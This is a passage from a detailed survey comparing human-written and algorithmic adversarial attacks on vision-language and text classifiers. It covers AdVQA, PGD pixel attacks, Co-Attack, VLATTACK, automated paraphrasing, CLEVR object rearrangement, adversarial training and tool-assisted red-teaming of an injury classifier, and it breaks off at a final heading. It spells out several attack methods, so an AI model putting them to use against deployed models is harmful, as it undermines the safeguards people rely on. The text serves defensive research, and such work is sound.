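The attacked copy scores above zero because VQA scoring gives an answer about a third of a point for each of the ten annotators who gave it, up to one full point. When asked how many people were visible in one room, five annotators said "six", three said "seven", one said "five" and one said "eight". A model that answers "seven" gets nearly full marks, even if the checkers who saw that answer thought it was wrong. On questions where all ten annotators agreed, the attacked copy scored about 0.1%.

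The new copy does better mainly because nobody selected the questions for its mistakes. Suppose people ask 100 yes-or-no questions that are too hard for either copy, so both guess. The attacked copy gets 50 wrong, and the researchers keep those 50. The attacked copy scores 0% on those, while the new copy guesses and scores about 50%. In the actual experiment, the new copy scored 52.7% on yes-or-no questions.

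Sheng and colleagues offer two other explanations. Writers may have learned the quirks of the copy they were attacking. The researchers also chose the best saved version of every other model by its score on AdVQA's validation questions, which didn't exist yet when they chose the attacked copy.

Writers don't seem to have found weaknesses specific to this architecture. Most of the other models that combined images and text scored between 25% and 29%, about the same as the new copy. One of them was VILLA, whose developers had trained it to resist automated attacks.

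A model can also score 27% without much skill. Always answering "no", "2" or "unanswerable", depending on the type of question, scores 27.4%, and BERT scores 26.9% without any image. BERT did best of all on the yes-or-no questions. The correct answer to these was "no" 62% of the time, so the attacked copy's mistakes on them were mostly "yes" answers.

People scored 91.2% on AdVQA, higher than on VQA v2. Checkers had already removed questions that they considered ambiguous, which probably helped.

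### Three rounds on other images

Li, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial VQA*, ran a similar project in three rounds and retrained the target models after each one. The targets were LXMERT and two sizes of UNITER, networks pretrained on large collections of images with text and then trained on VQA. The website picked one at random for each question so that writers couldn't adapt to a single model. The images came from outside COCO. The first two rounds used web images, and the third added pictures posted by internet users and frames from films.

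Writers had up to five tries per image. They marked each model answer as definitely correct, definitely wrong or not sure, and supplied the right answer if it was definitely wrong. Nine other people then answered the question and stated how confident they were.

| Round | Claimed error rate | Verified error rate | Average tries | Seconds per verified example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.9% | 35.2% | 1.6 | 71 |
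| 2 | 56.1% | 49.0% | 1.5 | 54 |
| 3 | 50.7% | 34.4% | 1.6 | 57 |
| All | 50.9% | 38.1% | 1.6 | 61 |

In Adversarial NLI, the verified error rate fell by more than half after the first round. Here it rose from 35.2% to 49.0%, even though the models had trained on the first round's questions and the images came from the same source. Li and colleagues suggest the writers were learning faster than the models. The rate fell in the third round, but they attribute this to that round's images, film frames that mostly show people, as many COCO images do.

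An analysis of 300 questions per round supports their view that writers were learning. Counting questions rose from 23.3% of the sample to 30.0% and then 35.3%. Questions about how objects relate to each other rose from 8.3% to 27.7% and then 28.3%. The counting questions also became harder, with more small or partly hidden objects.

Training on these questions improved the models only slightly. These are the smaller UNITER model's scores on each round's test questions:

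| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VQA data | 17.9 | 18.6 | 20.2 |
| Plus round 1 | 22.9 | 17.4 | 20.6 |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 24.8 | 23.9 | 18.7 |
| Plus all three rounds | 24.9 | 23.9 | 23.3 |

Each round's training data raised the score on that round by about 4.5 to 6.5 points, but the score on the next round fell slightly. This partly reflects how the researchers collected the questions. The second round's target models had already trained on the first round, so questions that this training helped them answer did not count as successful attacks. The table may therefore understate how much training on one round helps on the next.

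Some of the improvement didn't depend on the images. When the researchers blanked out the images, the same training still raised the model's scores by 1.5 to 3.7 points. The model may have learned, for example, that "2" is a less reliable guess here than in VQA v2.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the new questions made UNITER more robust elsewhere. They compared training on VQA v2 alone with training on VQA v2 and Adversarial VQA together:

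| Test | VQA v2 alone | With Adversarial VQA |
|---|---|---|
| Questions reworded by people | 64.56 | 65.42 |
| Questions with added negation or logic | 54.54 | 55.10 |
| A second set of logical questions | 50.00 | 51.36 |
| Consistency between a question and its sub-questions | 56.80 | 57.93 |
| Answers that changed after image edits, first set (lower is better) | 8.44 | 8.43 |
| Answers that changed after image edits, second set (lower is better) | 39.97 | 38.40 |

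All six results improved with the new data, but none by more than 1.6 points. Gains this small could partly reflect random differences between training runs, although it would be unusual for chance alone to produce gains on all six tests.

The researchers estimate that people score 78.2% on Adversarial VQA. The best model in 2021 scored about 26%, but classifiers then had to choose answers from a fixed list, and most couldn't read text in images. Many vision-language models in 2026 can read text and write their answers freely, so asking for the name on a boat is probably a much weaker attack now. Asking a model to count half-hidden objects may still work, but the 2021 scores don't show whether it does.

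### Changing every pixel slightly

A pixel attack keeps the question and alters the image. The simplest version is the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps instead, each meant to increase the model's error:

x(t+1) = Π[x(t) + α · sign(∇J(x(t)))]

Here x(t) is the image after t steps, J is the model's error and ∇J is its gradient. The sign function reduces each gradient to +1 or −1, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the step size α. The projection Π then keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and within the range that an image file can store. The attack is usually white-box, since it needs the gradient.

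Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022) set ε at 2/255 and took ten steps in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*. Image files commonly store brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, so a pixel at 120 could end up anywhere between 118 and 122. With a step size of 1.25 on that scale, the first step might take it to 121.25. A second step in the same direction would reach 122.5, which the projection would cut to 122. If the gradient then changed sign, the third step would bring the pixel back to 120.75. The later steps are useful because the best direction for one pixel depends on how the others have changed.

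For a VQA classifier, J can be the model's error on the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues also wanted to attack tasks without a fixed set of labels, such as finding the right caption for a photograph, so they made J the difference between the network's internal representations of the original and altered images. Increasing this difference tends to disrupt whatever the network does next.

Changing pixels by two brightness levels is too small an edit to affect the correct answer, but a successful attack of this kind reveals little about the model's other weaknesses. If the attack changes the model's answer to "How many dogs are there?" from 2 to 3, it doesn't show whether the model struggles with counting, with dogs or with neither. Questions written by people can at least be sorted by what answering them requires.

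### Changing the image and the words together

An algorithm can also attack both inputs at once. Zhang and colleagues tested this on ALBEF, a network that processes images and text separately before combining them. The pixel attack used the limit above, and the text attack replaced one word. ALBEF had to rank the right caption first for photographs from two collections, and the table shows how often each attack succeeded. All three attacks targeted the network's full combined representation of image and text.

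| What the attack changed | Flickr30K | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 7.7% | 15.0% |
| Pixels | 60.0% | 54.3% |
| Both | 65.7% | 60.5% |

Changing the pixels did far more damage than changing a word. But the image attack could adjust every pixel while the text attack could change only one word, so the result doesn't prove that images are the weaker input. A different text attack, aimed at a summary of the combined representation, reached 13.7% on Flickr30K and 26.8% on COCO, still well below the pixel attack.

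Adding the word change to the pixel change raised the success rate only a little. If the two attacks succeeded independently on Flickr30K, at least one would work 63% of the time (1 − 0.923 × 0.4), close to the 65.7% the researchers measured for the combined attack.

Separate attacks on the image and the text can even cancel each other out. Zhang and colleagues give an example from visual entailment, which is like NLI with a photograph as the premise. Changing only the image flipped the model's prediction from entailment to contradiction, but the attack failed when they also changed the text without regard to the image. Their method, Co-Attack, coordinates the two changes so that both push the combined representation away from the original. For networks that never combine the two inputs, it pushes the image's representation away from the text's. They report that Co-Attack outperformed earlier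 attacks on several tasks and models.

Those experiments covered caption retrieval, visual entailment and finding the part of an image that a phrase describes, but not VQA. *VLATTACK* (2023) covered six tasks, including VQA, across five models. It searches for changes to the image and the text separately, then for combinations of the two. It also assumes less access to the target model. Developers often train a public network further for their own task, and *VLATTACK* uses the public version to attack the adapted one. It beat the single-input and joint attacks it was compared with.

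Joint attacks still need someone to read the altered text, since one new word can change what the question is about.

### Rewording the question automatically

Other programs leave the image unchanged and reword the question. Ribeiro and colleagues applied their paraphrasing method to a VQA model that chose among four answers, and counted how many correct predictions each resulting rule changed.

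| Rule | Example | Change in answer | Correct predictions that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What" to "which" before a noun | Which color is the jet? | gray to white | 3.9% |
| Contract the verb after "what" or "who" | Who's holding the baby? | woman to man | 3.3% |
| "Color" to "colour" | What colour is the tray? | pink to green | 2.2% |
| Contract "is" after "where" or "how" | Where's the jet? | sky to airport | 2.1% |

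The training data contained no questions beginning with "which", and Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that it had mostly American spellings. These failures reflect small gaps in the data. Adding reworded questions to the training set cut the share of correct predictions that the rules flipped from 12.6% to 1.4%. The model's error on ordinary questions rose from 44.4% to 45.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

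UNITER gained much less from training on the questions people wrote for Adversarial VQA. A model can learn from a few examples that "colour" means "color", but not how to count small objects. The two experiments used different models, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Li and colleagues tried three automatic rewording attacks on questions about 5,000 COCO images and compared the results with their human writers:

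| Attack | Average tries | Reported error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues' paraphrases | 3.0 | 11.6% |
| TextFooler | 39.5 | 1.4% |
| SememePSO | 35.9 | 88.6% |
| People | 1.6 | 38.1% |

TextFooler does surprisingly badly on VQA questions, given that it fools many text classifiers more than 80% of the time. The questions may contain too few words it can replace. It skips stop words, so in "What color is the cat?" it can replace only "color" and "cat".

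SememePSO's 88.6% success rate is misleading because it attacked only questions of more than ten words and skipped 94.8% of the set. If the rate applies only to the questions it attacked, it fooled the model on about 4.6% of all questions.

Some of those errors may not be real either. Two words can be close in meaning but refer to different things in a photograph. Li and colleagues give the example of "window" and "skylights". SememePSO's swaps are particularly risky because its word database treats "pie" and "cake" as interchangeable. If a photograph shows a brown pie and a white cake, swapping one word for the other changes the correct answer to a question about colour.

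Li and colleagues conclude that people need fewer tries than programs and succeed more often. Their figures show that asking new questions works better as an attack than rewording old ones. The figures are weaker evidence that people are better adversaries, because people worked on different images from the programs and could ask about anything in them. The human success rate also counts only verified errors, while the programs' rates count changed answers that may be correct.

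### Moving the objects

*Measuring CLEVRness* (Mouselinos, Michalewski and Malinowski, 2022) describes an attack that visibly changes an image without changing the correct answer. It works on CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with up to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders. Each question comes with a short program that calculates the answer from a list of the objects and their positions. If an object moves, rerunning the program gives the correct answer for the new scene.

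The attacking network receives the question and the list of objects, and proposes a horizontal and vertical shift for each object on a seven-by-seven grid. It can't add or remove objects, or move the camera or lights. One check rejects any arrangement that changes the correct answer. Another rejects scenes where objects go out of bounds, stand too close together or hide each other almost completely. If the scene passes, graphics software draws it and the target model answers the question again.

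The network learns by trial and error. It earns 1 point for changing a correct answer to a wrong one and 0.1 for changing an answer that was already wrong. It loses 0.1 if the answer stays the same and 0.8 if the scene is invalid. It receives only the target model's answers, not its gradients or confidence.

Mouselinos and colleagues trained a new attacker for each set of 10, 100 or 1,000 image-question pairs and repeated each experiment 30 times. The table shows four of their seven target models. "Random" is a search that tried up to 5,000 valid arrangements per question, on sets of 10 pairs where the trained attacker had succeeded.

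| Target model | Ordinary accuracy | 10 pairs | 100 pairs | 1,000 pairs | Worst run, 10 pairs | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAN | 72.1 | 61.8 | 66.1 | 70.2 | 28.0 | 71.6 |
| FiLM | 96.2 | 83.9 | 89.1 | 93.8 | 48.0 | 95.8 |
| TbD | 99.1 | 94.0 | 96.6 | 98.0 | 69.0 | 99.1 |
| MDETR | 99.7 | 93.7 | 96.1 | 98.5 | 60.0 | 99.7 |

On average, the attack lowers the accuracy of the two strongest models by five or six points on small sets and by just over one point on large sets, where a single attacker has to learn to mislead the model about many different scenes. The largest drops, such as MDETR's fall from 100% to 60%, come from the most successful of many attempts on only ten questions, so the averages describe the attack better.

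Random rearrangement barely affected any model, so the failures are rare and the attacker needs training to find them. A person moving objects by hand would probably conclude that these models were reliable. The strongest models were most vulnerable on questions about how many objects there were or whether a given object was present. Counting is therefore a weakness here too, even though the scenes are simple and the attack never changes the question.

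The researchers also checked whether the new scenes confused people. Participants saw 20 questions, each with a scene before and after the change, and reported whether the answer had stayed the same. They were right for 91% of the changes that had fooled a model without altering the correct answer, and for 95% of the changes that had altered it. In earlier work, people answered 92.6% of ordinary CLEVR questions correctly, so the new scenes don't seem to have been much harder.

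That evidence is thin, since there were only 20 questions and the paper doesn't state how many people took part. Someone who gave the same wrong answer to both scenes would also have counted as correct. The program that recalculates each answer provides a stronger guarantee, but it works only because the scenes are artificial. Ordinary photographs don't come with a complete list of the objects in them, and there is no simple way to move one object and redraw the rest.

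Mouselinos and colleagues retrained one model on rearranged scenes, which made it only marginally more robust and slightly less accurate on ordinary CLEVR questions.

### The same images and questions for both

One experiment did give people and a program the same images and questions. Ribeiro and colleagues took 100 image-question pairs that their VQA model had answered correctly. As with their sentiment sentences, three crowdworkers had ten attempts each to reword every question, and the program produced its own paraphrase. If a rewording changed the model's answer, at least ten other people, who could see the image, rated how close it was to the original. It counted only if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5.

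People succeeded in 101 of 300 cases (34%) and the program in 36%, which is effectively a tie. The researchers checked both the model's answer and the meaning, so these figures are valid yields, not just success rates.

People had ten attempts, while the program could test many more paraphrases, but only people could see the image. If a photograph shows only one man, a person can change "the man" to "the man in the hat" without changing which man the question is about. Ribeiro and colleagues found that people used the image this way.

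Together with the results from Li and colleagues, this suggests that people's advantage in VQA comes largely from being free to ask something new. When they had to keep the meaning of an existing question, they did no better than a paraphrasing program from 2018. This is an inference across two studies that used different models and images.

No known study compares people with pixel attacks or scene-changing programs on the same pairs. Comparing people with pixel attacks would make little sense, since nobody can work out by hand which of thousands of values to raise or lower. But researchers could easily compare people with scene-changing programs by letting people move the same objects on the same grid, showing them the model's answer after each attempt and applying the same automatic checks.

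## How far do the two sets of failures overlap?

The failures that people and search algorithms find could overlap in three ways. Both might break the same texts. Both might exploit the same weakness in the model, such as its reliance on one strong word. Or a defence against one kind of attack might also stop the other. One kind of overlap doesn't guarantee another. If a person and an algorithm break the same text through different weaknesses, fixing one weakness may stop only one of the attacks.

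### Breaking the same texts

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, people and four algorithms attacked the same 170 film reviews. People fooled the model on 83 reviews, TextFooler on 169 and SememePSO on all 170. TextFooler must therefore have succeeded on at least 82 of the 83 reviews where people did, and SememePSO on all 83.

This overlap doesn't show strong agreement, because the algorithm breaks almost every review. Any 83 reviews chosen at random would have given the same result. Counting only valid successes hardly helps. TextFooler had about 157 of these and people about 48, so the two sets must share at least 35 reviews and can share at most 48. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about 44.

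Comparing people with the two weaker algorithms would be more informative. BAE broke 73 reviews and Genetic broke 65. If their successes were independent of people's, people would also have broken about 36 of BAE's reviews and 32 of Genetic's. The study doesn't report the actual overlaps, which could be far higher or lower. Even a large overlap could just mean that some reviews are easy for both people and algorithms to break. For example, if the model is only 60% confident in its label, almost any edit may flip it.

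### Exploiting the same weakness

To find out whether a person and an algorithm exploit the same weakness, researchers would have to compare their edits. They could start by counting the words in each review that both changed, and checking that count against the overlap expected by chance. At the average substitution rates, a person changes about 16 words of a 215-word review and TextFooler about 18. If both picked words at random, they would share one or two. But TextFooler skips stop words, and a person has little reason to replace "the". If both choose from the same 100 content words, chance gives about three shared words, so only a count well above three, such as ten, would suggest a shared weakness.

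Many swaps are also unnecessary for flipping the label. In the review with the word "dullest", the person made seven swaps, while TextFooler flipped the label by replacing that word alone. Researchers could restore the changed words one at a time and keep only the swaps that the flip depends on. This would keep extra edits from hiding cases where a person and an algorithm found the same weakness.

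Two adversaries can change the same word but exploit different weaknesses. Suppose a person replaces "good" with "watchable" and an algorithm replaces it with "buen". The person's edit works because the model underrates faint praise, and the algorithm's works because the model mishandles a word it has rarely seen. Training the model on more rare words might block the algorithm's edit but not the person's. Edits to different words can also exploit the same weakness, such as the model ignoring context. A useful measure of overlap would therefore compare what the model relied on before and after each edit, as well as which words changed.

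Neither of the two papers on the 170 reviews reports such a measure. In their 2022 reanalysis, Mozes and colleagues pooled all the swaps from each attack before comparing the words' frequency, similarity in meaning, position and sentiment. Two adversaries could match on all four without ever changing the same word. The reanalysis lists a few swaps, and "awful" to "terrible" appears for people, TextFooler and Genetic. But the list shows each attack's closest pairs in meaning, where obvious synonyms are bound to turn up. The edited reviews are public, so anyone could count the shared words without a new experiment. Finding out which swaps affected the target model's output would also require a copy of the model.

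The closest available figure for overlap comes from a different set of reviews, in which the MiCE program changed about 30% of the words that experts changed. The experts were trying to reverse each review's real sentiment, so the figure is only a rough guide to how much human and automated attacks overlap.

Any measure of overlap between people and algorithms also needs to be compared with how much people overlap with each other. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) describes attacks on a classifier that detects injuries in stories. Most of the adversarial examples that hired contractors found involved indirect injuries. After about an hour of attempts, one of the researchers got a much blunter passage past the classifier, in which a character's "heart exploded, and he died instantly". The paper calls this dependence on the particular adversary a serious limitation.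 If two people can differ this much, a small overlap between one person and one algorithm doesn't show that people and algorithms find different things.

### Defending against one attack and facing the other

Testing defences avoids these difficulties. If training a model against one attack also protects it from the other, the two attacks probably exploit a shared weakness, even if nobody can identify it.

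The five models whose AdvGLUE scores appear above rank in the same order on word-level attacks and on the human-written ANLI examples. That isn't enough to show that the two sets of failures overlap, because stronger models tend to do better on most tests. A proper test would train one copy of a model against a single kind of attack, leave another copy alone, and compare both copies on the other kind.

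In *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning*, Gan, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced VILLA, which they used to add adversarial training to the vision-language model UNITER. UNITER turns each image region and each word into a list of numbers. VILLA slightly shifts these numbers, rather than the pixels or words themselves, in whatever direction most increases the model's error. The shifted numbers needn't correspond to any word, so VILLA doesn't have to find replacement words that keep the meaning.

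For each training example x, the model tries to minimise

L(x) + max L(x + δ) + α · max D(x + δ, x)

L is the model's error, and δ is a shift whose size can't exceed a fixed limit. D measures how much the shift changes the model's confidences across all the answers, and α sets the weight of that term. The first term trains the model to answer correctly on ordinary inputs, the second to answer correctly under the worst allowed shift, and the third to keep its confidences steady. Training applies the shifts to the image and the words separately and adds the results.

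To find a bad shift, the algorithm uses a version of projected gradient descent, the method behind the pixel attacks, and typically takes three steps from a small random start. The model learns from the shifts at every step. Gan and colleagues used this procedure in the later part of pretraining and again when training the model for a particular task.

Although adversarial training began as a defence, Gan and colleagues wanted better accuracy on ordinary inputs, and their main experiments include no attacks. They did get better accuracy. Sheng and colleagues later trained their own copies of both models and tested them on AdVQA, whose questions people wrote to fool a different VQA model:

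| Test | UNITER, base | VILLA, base | UNITER, large | VILLA, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions, as tested by Gan and colleagues | 72.70 | 73.59 | 73.82 | 74.69 |
| Ordinary questions, as tested by Sheng and colleagues | 71.87 | 70.94 | 73.57 | 72.29 |
| AdVQA, human-written attacks | 25.16 | 25.14 | 26.94 | 25.79 |

Sheng and colleagues found VILLA's performance surprisingly poor and suggested that it may resist automated attacks better than human ones. Their figures support only the weaker conclusion that VILLA's training brought no benefit on the human-written questions. The smaller models are level. The larger VILLA trails by 1.15 points, but it also trails by 1.28 points on ordinary questions, so the human attacks don't seem to have hurt it in particular. Sheng and colleagues also give only one score per model, with no indication of how much scores vary between training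 runs.

The comparison has two other weaknesses. VILLA's advantage on ordinary questions disappeared when Sheng and colleagues trained it, so they may not have tested the method at its best. All four models also scored below 27.4%, the score from always giving the most common answer for each type of question, so a modest gain in robustness might not show up.

However, Sheng and colleagues raised the AdVQA scores of two other models by training them further on a separate set of AdVQA questions. VisualBERT's score rose from 28.70 to 33.10, and ViLBERT's rose from 27.36 to 32.85. Part of the gain may come from learning which answers are common in AdVQA, but the gain is still much larger than any difference between VILLA and UNITER.

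We should expect little transfer, because VILLA's training makes the model's answer stable when its input barely changes. A question about how many cartoon drawings are on a cat's tie isn't a small change to a question the model can already answer. If the model can't count the drawings, this training will just make it give the same wrong number more consistently.

A similar experiment on text gives a slightly more hopeful result. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) uses a DeBERTa classifier that detects descriptions of people being injured. The researchers trained one version against shifts in the numbers that represent words, much as VILLA does, and another against shifts in the third of the network's 24 hidden layers, after it has begun to combine the words. They trained neither version on attacks made of text. They tested both on ordinary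 texts and on attacks that people had written for the earlier injury project.

Shifting the hidden layer gave a better trade-off between ordinary performance and robustness over much of the range the researchers tried. So the place where training disturbs the network affects how well the defence carries over to attacks that weren't used in training. But this result only compares two defences, and the better one could still fail against many human attacks. The classifier was also unusual because the researchers had planted eight mislabelled examples in its training data, each repeated 250 times, to see whether the later training would remove their influence.

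Both experiments used shifts inside the network, which are easier to compute than attacks on real text but may exploit different weaknesses. A model trained on TextFooler's output might therefore do better or worse against people than VILLA or the injury classifier did.

### What human-written attacks teach a model

Models trained on human-written attacks provide evidence in the other direction. The main question is whether this training makes them more robust in general or only against attacks of the same kind.

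Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested this by randomly assigning crowdworkers to three groups. One group wrote questions to fool BERT, one wrote questions to fool another network, ELECTRA, and one wrote ordinary questions with no model involved. Each question was to be answered by selecting words from a short Wikipedia passage. All three groups saw the same 10,000 passages and wrote five questions for each. The base pay was the same, but workers facing a model also earned 15 cents for each question that fooled it.

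The researchers then built three training sets of equal size. For example, if three of the five questions about a passage had fooled BERT, the first set received those three, the second received three of the five chosen at random, and the third received three ordinary questions about the same passage. Comparing the sets separates the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding.

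The table shows how often RoBERTa's answers exactly matched the correct ones after training on each set of about 11,300 questions. The first three tests are the human-written attacks from *Beat the AI*, and the other five were selected from 12 further datasets.

| Test | Ordinary questions | Questions that fooled BERT | Random questions from workers trying to fool BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on RoBERTa | 12.8 | 21.9 | 21.3 |
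| Attacks on BERT | 20.0 | 30.2 | 31.3 |
| Attacks on BiDAF | 40.0 | 46.3 | 48.0 |
| DROP | 24.4 | 34.1 | 38.1 |
| SQuAD | 66.4 | 60.0 | 65.4 |
| NewsQA | 44.0 | 33.8 | 39.5 |
| TriviaQA | 47.0 | 37.0 | 43.3 |
| SearchQA | 24.9 | 15.3 | 17.0 |

Training on human attacks helped against other human attacks, even though different people had written them against different models. So different groups of attackers find related failures, despite the contrast between the contractors and the researcher in the injury project. DROP is consistent with this, because its writers also had to fool a model.

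On most of the ordinary datasets, models did worse when trained on the adversarial questions than on ordinary ones. For BERT, ordinary questions gave significantly better results on nine of the 12 datasets. Adding the new questions to 23,100 existing ones, instead of using them alone, reduced this disadvantage on some datasets but didn't remove it.

In samples of equal size, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT. Kaushik and colleagues suspect that BERT was good at dates and that workers noticed this and asked about other things. A model trained only on the questions that fooled BERT gets little practice with dates, which are common in ordinary use.

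Models usually learned more from the random questions than from the successful ones, so the benefit came mainly from the writers trying to fool a model. Wrong answers may partly explain the difference, since they are more common among apparent successes and other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions.

The experiment covers a single round of attacks on models that never changed. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) studied what happens over many rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. To make this affordable, they used only ten passages and had crowdworkers write NLI hypotheses about them for 20 rounds, with 550 hypotheses per round. One group wrote without a model, another attacked a fixed RoBERTa model, and a third attacked a model that was trained on the group's own examples after every round.

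By the last round, the attacks had become quite demanding. Someone writing without a model about a biographical passage on Michael Faraday wrote "michael faraday's mother was named margaret". Someone facing the updated model wrote "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts". This follows from the passage but takes some counting, and the model got it wrong.

For the main test, Wallace and colleagues, along with five other researchers, wrote about 1,000 new hypotheses on the same passages, without a model to attack. After the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary examples was ahead. After 20 rounds, the model trained on attacks against an updated model led with 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary examples, which implies that the ordinary-example model scored about 79%. People scored 93.2%. Each adversarial example cost roughly twice as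 much as an ordinary one, but adding more ordinary examples had stopped helping much.

The pattern also held for ALBERT, a different network from RoBERTa, which scored 83.1% after training on the ordinary examples and 85.8% after training on the attacks against the updated model.

These results look more favourable than those of Kaushik and colleagues, but the extra rounds may not fully explain the difference. Each model was trained on roughly 700 examples about each of the ten test passages, so it may have learned a great deal about those passages. On two established NLI tests with other texts, all three training methods gave about the same accuracy as the original model.

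One of those two tests, HANS, comes closest to an automated attack. Its sentence pairs come from templates, and many of the hypotheses reuse words from the premise without following from it, which catches models that treat shared words as a sign of entailment. That shortcut was less reliable in the attacks on the updated model than in ordinary data. When nearly all of a hypothesis's words came from the premise, the label was entailment 47.3% of the time in the attacks, compared with 54.2% in the ordinary data. Yet the models trained on those attacks did no better on HANS. A few thousand examples based on ten passages may have been too few to undo a shortcut learned in earlier training on much larger datasets.

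Neither project tested its models against a search algorithm. Wallace and colleagues argue that automated attacks make poorer training data because each program produces one kind of change, such as a paraphrase, while people can write anything. That is plausible, but they compared the variety of their human-written attacks only with that of other human writing. In Adversarial VQA, training on human-written questions made a model's answers only slightly more stable when the images were edited. Those edits were fixed rather than chosen by a program to fool the model.

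The 20 rounds might help against at least one automated attack. A model that saw only the hypothesis could guess the label 75.4% of the time in the ordinary data but 69.7% in the attacks on the updated model. Such a model can use associations between certain words and labels, which the researchers who found the "nobody" trigger blamed for the trigger's success. A model that has learned fewer of these associations might be harder to fool by adding "nobody" to a hypothesis. Wallace and colleagues have released their models, so a short program could test this without crowdworkers.

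## What changes when people and machines attack together?

People who get suggestions from a program find a model's errors faster than people who work alone. In one experiment, suggestions cut the average time per successful attack from 20 minutes to 13. In another, they cut the median time per verified error from 81 minutes to 11. It is less clear whether the errors themselves are any better, because neither experiment measured what the program would have found without a person.

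A person can take over any part of an automated attack. Checking the constraints is the obvious choice, because programs are bad at judging whether a swap has changed the meaning.

### Choosing from a program's list of words

You and Lowd (2022), in *Towards Stronger Adversarial Baselines Through Human-AI Collaboration*, built an interface with four modes, two of which combine a person with an algorithm:

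| Mode | What the person sees | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Auto | A finished automated attack | Rate it |
| Manual | The target model's prediction | Edit the text unaided |
| Select | The words the algorithm would attack, with substitutes for each | Change up to five of them, using the list or another word |
| Saliency | Every word coloured by its importance, updated after each edit | Change more words if the sentence needs it |

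The suggestions come from TextFooler, BAE and PWWS, a greedy attack that takes its synonyms from the thesaurus WordNet. The target is RoBERTa.

One film-review sentence describes a road trip with plenty of Pabst Blue Ribbon beer. PWWS replaced "Blue" with "disconsolate", a synonym for the mood, which flipped the model's label from positive to negative with 84% confidence. A person replaced "Blue Ribbon" with "cheap", which flipped the label with 83% confidence, and the sentence still made sense. This text was easy to attack because the model started with only 62% confidence in "positive".

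You and Lowd tested the system by using it themselves, and produced 532 altered sentences. Unaided editing succeeded least often, while editing with either kind of help came close to the algorithms' success rate. Their sentences scored higher than the algorithms' for grammar and plausibility, and took fewer queries but more effort to produce.

These pilot results are weak evidence. The two researchers rated their own sentences, expected the assisted modes to do well, and published the rates only as charts. The modes also differ in how many words a person may change, and that difference could explain part of any gap in their results. A full study with about 54 participants was still awaiting ethics approval when the paper came out in May 2022. One part of the study's plan has participants finish the unaided modes first, which would make it hard to separate the benefit of help from that of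 practice. Another part mentions varying the order.

A person can add more when the algorithm's word swaps often make the original label wrong. In the experiment by Mozes and colleagues, TextFooler's swaps rarely did this to full-length reviews, which left little for a person to fix. Automated swaps do more damage to short texts, so human judgement should help a lot with the single sentences used in the pilot by You and Lowd.

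People can also supply that judgement after the attack by filtering the algorithm's output, and this is the right baseline for a collaborative tool. Suppose an algorithm flips the classifier's label on 90 of 100 sentences, and 60 of those keep their sentiment. Someone who only discards the bad examples ends up with 60 valid ones. If a person choosing words during the attack gets 70, working together has added 10. Comparing the 70 with the 30 that the person might have managed alone would greatly overstate the benefit of collaboration.

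### Finding rare failures faster

The injury classifier in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* was much harder to fool than the models in *Adversarial NLI*. It reads three sentences of a story and decides whether the next sentence introduces an injury. To fool it, contractors had to write a passage that they thought introduced an injury but that the classifier scored below 5%. Working unaided, they took an average of 20 minutes per passage.

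The researchers therefore gave them a tool that highlights the words that affect the score most, according to the gradient. Clicking on a word lists plausible replacements and insertions from a language model, ranked by how far each would lower the score. The tool does much of what TextFooler does, but a person decides which changes to accept and can rewrite anything by hand.

| Target | Minutes per success, without the tool | Minutes per success, with the tool |
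|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 20 (95% interval 16 to 24) | 13 (12 to 14) |
| After adversarial training | 44 (31 to 67) | 26 (24 to 29) |

The tool cut contractors' time by 35% on the first classifier and 41% on the second. Contractors also reported that the task was much more frustrating without it. The experiment always offered highlighting and suggestions together, so it doesn't show which of them helped. In the word-substitution study, people's choices were almost unrelated to the saliency colours, which makes the suggestions the more likely cause.

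The extra speed doesn't seem to have come from careless labelling. When contractors labelled the examples, they found an injury in 46% of the unaided attacks and 62% of the tool-assisted ones used for training. However, this wasn't a controlled comparison, because the researchers collected the assisted examples later, when the writers may have had more practice.

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time people needed to find a successful attack, both with the tool (a factor of 2.0) and without it (2.2). This hints that aided and unaided attacks exploit the same weaknesses. If the tool had mainly led people to odd word choices they would never make alone, training on its examples should have given less protection against unaided attacks. This is only weak evidence, because the training data also included 1,492 unaided attacks and thousands of paraphrases of them.

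Contractors using the tool still produced borderline cases, especially against the stronger classifiers. One researcher rated the severity of ten assisted examples per classifier, without knowing which classifier each had fooled. The most severe example against the original classifier refers to a character's missing hand. The most severe against the final classifier is a scene in the afterlife where a character sees her father, which implies that he has died. A reader could reasonably doubt that this sentence introduces an injury. The research team found blunter attacks by trying different ideas with the same tool, so the tool made people faster but did not give them the ideas they lacked.

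The time attackers needed to break each classifier did reveal a difference that ordinary testing missed. The original classifier and its three successors each missed two or three of the 2,447 injurious passages in a test set of 100,033 ordinary passages. Those results could not have shown that one classifier was twice as hard to break as another, although the tests also used a much stricter cut-off than the attacks. Redwood Research, which ran the project, had hoped to build a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell, and later acknowledged that it had fallen short.

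### Letting the machine write whole tests

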